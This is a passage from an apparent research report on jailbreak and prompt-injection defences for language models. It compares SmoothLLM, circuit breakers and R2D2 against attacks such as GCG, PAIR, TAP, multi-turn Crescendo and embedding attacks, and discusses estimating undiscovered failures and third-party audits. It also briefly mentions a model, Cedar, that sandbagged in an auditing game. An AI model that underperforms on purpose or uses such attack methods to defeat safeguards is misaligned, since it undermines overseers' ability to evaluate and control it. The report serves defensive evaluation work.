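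In the original tests, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 without SmoothLLM, and less than 1% of the time on either model with it. Against PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. With one setting, the defence also lowered Vicuna's score on a test of everyday reasoning from 77.4% to 71.9%.

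Robey and colleagues state that they designed SmoothLLM "with adversarial suffix jailbreaks in mind". It also reduced the success rate of a random-search suffix attack to nearly zero. Like the perplexity filter, it targets the form of the attack, regardless of how the attacker found the suffix. Developers probably chose to defend against that form because GCG was well known. But other defences change the model itself, and Xu and colleagues find that one of these, fine-tuning, is among the most common kinds of defence.

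### Circuit breakers

Developers can fine-tune a model to resist one particular attack, as the developers of R2D2 did with GCG. Circuit breakers were an attempt to avoid depending on any particular attack. Some of GCG's inventors helped develop them, and Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, describe how the training works. For harmful text, it minimises

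loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the old and new activations)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the new activations away from the ones that used to lead to a harmful answer. A second loss keeps the activations for harmless text close to what they were.

The original tests covered nine kinds of attack, only two of which used gradients to search for inputs. The table shows some of the success rates for three models based on Mistral 7B. TAP is similar to PAIR, and the researchers reused prompts that TAP had generated for another model.

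| Attack | Ordinary model | R2D2 (trained against GCG) | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |

R2D2 looks like a model fitted to a gradient attack. It resisted GCG better than the model with circuit breakers did, but PAIR and TAP still usually succeeded against it. However, it also resisted handwritten jailbreaks and requests in other languages, neither of which involves gradients. Some of that resistance may come from other differences in its training, since it refused far more requests than the ordinary model even without an attack.

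Circuit breakers show no such pattern. On Llama 3 8B, they cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%, TAP's from 17.4% to 2.1%, and that of handwritten jailbreaks from 8.3% to zero. Of these attacks, PAIR was the most successful against the defence, though its rate still fell from 18.7% to 7.5%. The testing had gaps, because Zou and colleagues chose the defence's settings using a fixed set of attack prompts and limited their conclusions to single-turn conversations.

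A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated one of the gradient tests, the attack on raw embeddings. They changed the rule for updating the embeddings and started from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's. These changes raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 9.6% to 51.7% without extra computation. The rate rose to 100% when they generated 20 replies during each attack and counted the attack as a success if any reply was harmful.

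The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, and customers of a closed model can't use it. Schwinn and Geisler therefore treat it mainly as a sanity check. An attacker who can set the embeddings to anything should always succeed, so the original 9.6% was a sign that the test was too weak.

Other teams then attacked models with circuit breakers in different ways.

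| Test | Searches with the model's gradients? | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, original test | Yes | 2.5% | Zou and colleagues |
| PAIR, original test | No | 7.5% | Zou and colleagues |
| Embedding attack, original test | Yes | 9.6% | Zou and colleagues |
| Embedding attack, revised | Yes | 100% | Schwinn and Geisler |
| People in conversation, against Cygnet (a closed model with circuit breakers) | No | 70.4% | Li and colleagues |
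| GCG, scored on whole replies | Yes | 23% | Geisler and colleagues |
| Automated Crescendo | No | 54.2% | *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* |
| Prompts from reinforcement learning | No | 100% | Nasr and colleagues |

The models, budgets, judges and requests varied, so the table can't be used to rank the later attacks. But attacks with and without gradients both did badly in the original tests, and both kinds did much better after researchers improved them or tried longer conversations. If circuit breakers had been fitted specifically to gradients, PAIR should have done well from the start.

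*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* helps to explain why conversations worked. It describes a classifier that uses the model's activations to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, with 99.9% accuracy on single-message exchanges. The researchers applied it to the final, harmful answers from five Crescendo conversations. The more of the conversation the model could see, the less harmful the same answer looked in its activations. By the end of a conversation, the activations were closer to those for harmless text, so little triggered the circuit breakers.

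The number of messages hardly mattered. When the team pasted a whole conversation into one message, the activations were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. The defence's training data had lacked examples of harmful text in an innocent-looking context. Researchers could have added such examples whether or not they used gradients.

### Weak tests of any kind

Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 defences, offer a rival explanation for why so many fail. They think researchers test defences on attacks that don't adapt. Some researchers reuse a fixed list of prompts that worked on older models. Others run a standard attack such as GCG with little compute and without tailoring it to the defence. Either test can make a weak defence look strong.

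Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse 100 known prompts about bananas. A perfect score on a test made from those same prompts would not show whether the chatbot refuses new ones. Shen and colleagues found a similar problem with ChatGPT, where changing a tenth of the words in the best handwritten jailbreaks restored much of their effect.

The clearest numbers come from tests of prompt-injection defences. A benchmark's fixed injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and against the defence that repeats the user's request. When Nasr and colleagues had a language model rewrite the injections in response to each result, the success rate rose above 95% for both defences. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The low figures for all three defences were misleading,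 and none of them came from a gradient attack.

This explanation covers more cases than the one about gradients. It applies to circuit breakers, the prompt-injection defences, and even thermometer encoding, whose developers had tested it with an unsuitable attack. It also implies a different remedy, because replacing GCG with a list of famous jailbreaks would only lead developers to fit their defences to the list.

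The popularity of gradient attacks may still influence defences through the attacks' objective. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to concentrate on preventing the replies these attacks usually target, which begin with a phrase like "Sure, here is". A model could become very unlikely to use that opening and still give harmful answers that begin in other ways. Their results on circuit breakers are consistent with this. GCG succeeded 2% of the time with the usual target phrase and 14% with openings chosen to suit the model. But attacks that change tokens at random often target the same kind of opening, so dropping gradients wouldn't remove this bias.

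### How to tell the explanations apart

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients. Attacks without gradients may beat attacks with them, random guessing may find errors that a gradient search misses, and allowing larger changes to the input may not help the attack. Thermometer encoding had shown the first sign in its developers' own results. Adversarial images made using a different model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%.

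These signs are not conclusive even for images. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case. The signs are even harder to interpret for text. Prompting sometimes beats GCG on language models with no added defence, because searching through tokens is difficult. Schwinn and colleagues also point out that an image attack should always succeed if there is no limit on how much it can change the image, whereas even unlimited text attacks often fail without a lot of human effort.

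Researchers could separate the explanations better by training two copies of one model, one to resist GCG and the other to resist PAIR, with the same number of examples. They would then test both copies against both methods and against attacks used in neither copy's training, with the same requests, judge and budget. If the copy trained against GCG resisted only GCG, while the copy trained against PAIR resisted nearly everything, gradient attacks would be an unusually poor basis for defences. If each copy resisted only the attack it was trained on, the problem would be relying on a single attack, whatever its type.

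R2D2 was trained against GCG, a gradient attack, and resisted it far better than PAIR, which doesn't use gradients. Its weakness to PAIR could be due to training against a gradient attack or to training against only one attack. To tell which, researchers would need to train a matching model against PAIR and attack it with GCG.

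## Can the undiscovered failures be estimated, and would wider access reveal them?

If researchers run both gradient search and prompting on the same model, they can use the overlap between the failures each method finds to estimate roughly how many failures both missed.

The method comes from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches some more. If a quarter of the new catch have marks, the fish she marked were probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. Biologists call this capture-recapture. Software engineers adopted it in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, to estimate how many faults remain after people have inspected a piece of software. With two searches, the formula is

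total ≈ first count × second count ÷ shared count

In an invented example, one team uses gradients and finds 40 failures in a model, another finds 50 by prompting, and 10 failures are on both lists. Prompting therefore found a quarter of the gradient team's failures. If it also found a quarter of all the other failures, the 50 it found are a quarter of the total, so the model has about 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200 failures. Together the teams found 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 different failures, which leaves about 120 that neither team has found.

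Because the shared count is so small, chance can change the estimate a lot. With 7 shared failures instead of 10, the estimate would be about 286, and with 13 it would be about 154.

### When the estimate goes wrong

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a failure neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Methods that favour different classes of failure break this assumption, as in the earlier invented example of 100 gibberish strings and 100 bad habits.

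| | Gibberish strings | Bad habits | Both classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found with gradients | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Found by prompting | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Found by both | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Estimate from the formula | 100 | 100 | 288 |

The formula gives the right answer within each class, but for the two classes together it gives 288, which is 44% too high. This happens because each method mostly finds failures that the other tends to miss. Researchers could avoid the error by estimating each class separately, but they would have to know the classes in advance, and each estimate would rely on even fewer failures found by both methods.

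The estimate can also be too low. Suppose a model has 100 easy failures and 100 hard ones, and each method has a 50% chance of finding any easy failure and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. Each method finds about 55 failures, and both find about 25 of the same ones, so the formula gives roughly 120 instead of 200. Real methods probably favour different classes of failure but also tend to find the same easy ones, so it would be hard to tell whether an estimate was too high or too low.

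Failures that neither method can reach don't affect the estimate. If the model had another 1,000 faults that appeared only after a month of use, neither list would change, so the formula would give the same total. Both searches must also examine the same version of the model. If the developer fixes the first team's failures before the second team starts, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

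Even in software inspection, researchers had done little to check the method by the early 2000s. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, noted that few studies had compared the predicted number of remaining faults with the actual number. El Emam and Laitenberger found little research on how well the method works with only two inspectors, the case most like comparing gradients with prompting.

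### Four ways to search one program

Software security offers a precedent, because its researchers have searched the same programs by several methods and compared the results. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on OpenMRS, a medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. In planned manual testing, people wrote test cases in advance and then ran them. In exploratory manual testing, 62 students made up tests as they went along. Automated scanners attacked the running program without seeing its code, and static analysis tools searched the code for suspicious patterns.

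| Technique | Flaws found | Flaws no other technique found | More severe flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual testing | 37 | 11 | 32 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 157 | 165 |
| Automated scanning | 23 | 13 | 17 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 822 | 142 |

Together the techniques found 1,033 different flaws, but only 30 were found by more than one. The only flaw that static analysis shared with any other technique was an error page that revealed sensitive information, which every technique found. Static analysis found by far the most flaws, but the students found more of the severe ones.

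Static analysis requires the code, much as gradient search requires the weights, but access may not fully explain these results. Tools with identical access can also find very different flaws, depending on what their designers built them to look for. Elder and colleagues used two static analysis tools with the same access to the same code. Together the tools found 823 flaws, only 10 of which both detected. One found 58 injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands or code into a program, and the other found none.

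The capture-recapture formula does not work on these numbers. Static analysis found 823 flaws, the other three techniques found a combined 211, and one flaw was on both lists. The formula therefore gives an estimate of about 174,000 flaws in total, or one for every 23 lines of code. The techniques detected such different kinds of flaws that the small overlap is almost no guide to how many remain.

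The overlap also depends on what counts as the same flaw. Static analysis reported 233 functions that didn't sufficiently restrict web requests, while the scanners reported a similar problem as one flaw. AI researchers would likewise have to decide whether a hundred GCG suffixes that all make a model begin its reply with "Sure" count as a hundred failures or as one, and their decision would change the estimate.

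Elder and colleagues repeated a comparison that Austin and Williams made in 2011 on two other medical-records systems. An extended version of the 2011 study, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third system and described the sets of flaws as "largely orthogonal", meaning they hardly overlapped. The ranking of the techniques changed between the earlier and later work. Automated scanning found the most flaws per hour in the earlier work but was among the slowest techniques in the later study, perhaps because the earlier team counted every alert as a separate flaw. Both teams found little overlap, but their studies aren't fully independent because Williams worked on both.

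### Has anyone tried this with AI models?

There seems to be no well-known capture-recapture estimate of an AI model's undiscovered failures. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) may come closest, with an experiment on two versions of the prompting attack TAP. One version used a judge's scores to decide which prompts to keep working on, and the other used a score based on how the target model might continue its reply. On all four target models, each version found some jailbreaks that the other missed.

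This is evidence that changing the goal of a search changes what it finds. But both versions searched by revising prompts, so the experiment can't show how much the jailbreaks found by gradient attacks and by prompting overlap. Running the same version twice might also have produced some new jailbreaks by chance.

Researchers could test the formula with data that many of them already have. For example, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the same 240 requests. They could use the overlap between two of those attacks to estimate how many requests were breakable, then compare the estimate with the number that human testers broke. Any estimate above 240 would clearly be wrong. This test would cover only weaknesses that appear on the list of requests.

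A developer could estimate how many failures remain undiscovered by planting some in a model, as researchers do in auditing games, and seeing what share of them testers find. If testers find 5 of 20 planted failures, along with 12 natural ones, those 12 may also be a quarter of the total, which would mean the model has about 48 natural failures. This works only if natural failures are as easy to find as planted ones, and Shenoy and colleagues' small test suggests that they may be harder to find.

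### Four ways to widen the search

No formula can estimate how many failures exist in classes that nobody can reach, so several proposals aim to let outsiders reach more classes. These proposals affect the four biases differently.

| Proposal | Choice of models | Search method | Goal of the search | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient access to closed models | Reduces the bias | Reduces it on closed models | Leaves it | Leaves it, unless outsiders keep the right to publish |
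| Legal protection for testers | Reduces it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Reduces it somewhat |
| Shared computing for large open models | Reduces it among open models | Leaves it, or makes it worse | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Funded human red teaming | Depends on the sponsor | Reduces it | Reduces it if testers choose their own goals | Depends on the sponsor |

Structured access to a closed model would give outsiders what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which includes gradients but no copy of the weights. They describe three kinds of safeguards against leaks: purpose-built programming interfaces, secure research sites where auditors work in person, and legal arrangements like those other industries use for audits.

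Companies have argued that outsiders don't need to see inside their systems. In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Elder and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it for ordinary software, because static analysis found 822 flaws that the other techniques missed, though most were minor.

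Structured access would help most if it let outsiders train the model as well as compute gradients. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, prompts and probes didn't convince the investigators that the model Cedar was sandbagging, but training it did. Even with structured access, though, outsiders wouldn't know how to score a failure that nobody has thought of, and the developer could still insist on approving what they publish.

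In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer gives people partial access to a model first and can change its plans before it releases the weights, which it can't undo. If the developer also recorded which failures outsiders reported at each stage, researchers could make the kind of before-and-after comparison that Murray and colleagues made with research mice.

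A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue outsiders who test a product in good faith and follow agreed rules. AI testers may have an equal need for a promise that they won't lose their accounts. Limbach and colleagues lost theirs, and Feffer and colleagues got no reply when they asked for permission to test closed models. A safe harbour would probably lead to more tests of closed models and make testers less afraid to publish, but it wouldn't give anyone gradient access. Its rules could even narrow the search, because cautious testers would look only for the kinds of harm that the rules clearly cover.

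Shared research infrastructure would address a different obstacle. Open weights are free, but the computers that run the largest models are expensive. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A shared facility could run such large models and let researchers send in experiments, which would help them find weaknesses that small models don't have, like the one that Hoang and colleagues linked to skill at recognising harm. The facility wouldn't help anyone study closed models, and it could strengthen a preference for gradient methods by making them cheaper.

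Funding for human red teaming would pay for the long conversations and sudden changes of approach that automated attacks often lack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a large human red-teaming programme that received 113 reports of jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security faults. The researchers also estimated the testers' hours from query records and a survey, although they warn that testers may have overstated their time. Other programmes would be more informative if they also estimated hours, because a system that yields 113 jailbreaks in 500 hours is probably much weaker than one that yields the same number in 5,000.

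People who search freely can still concentrate on one kind of flaw. Students doing exploratory testing found 185 flaws in OpenMRS, of which 100 were cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code that runs in another user's browser. They found all 100 within a short time. A sponsor that pays the same for every successful attack on an AI model will probably receive many versions of whatever works first. Paying more for a new kind of failure than for another example of a known one would give testers a reason to look for other kinds.

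### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). Each company promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. But the pledges are voluntary and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

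It is unclear what the auditors will be able to see. Neither webindia123 nor Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions a required level of access to the models, though both go through the two-page accord layer by layer. Each company will presumably settle this with its own auditor, so one auditor might get the weights, the training records and millions of transcripts, while another might get a chat window and a folder of documents.

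The auditors' task is also narrower than a search for failures, since a control can operate as intended and still miss serious ones. For example, the monitors Anthropic tried after its cybersecurity incidents missed the worst incident. An auditor who checked only that such a monitor was running and processing every transcript would find nothing wrong with it.

Some professional auditors want firmer rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Both have a commercial interest, and Desai's firm sells such assessments. But their worry is reasonable, because a company that can choose its own auditor may prefer one that asks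 for less access.

Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Neither webindia123 nor Mascellino mentions a duty to publish the reports, so the public might learn little even if the auditors had full access. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditors' access and methods. A company could disclose both without revealing any weights, and readers could then tell whether a finding of "no serious problems" followed months of work with the model's internals or a week of sending it prompts.
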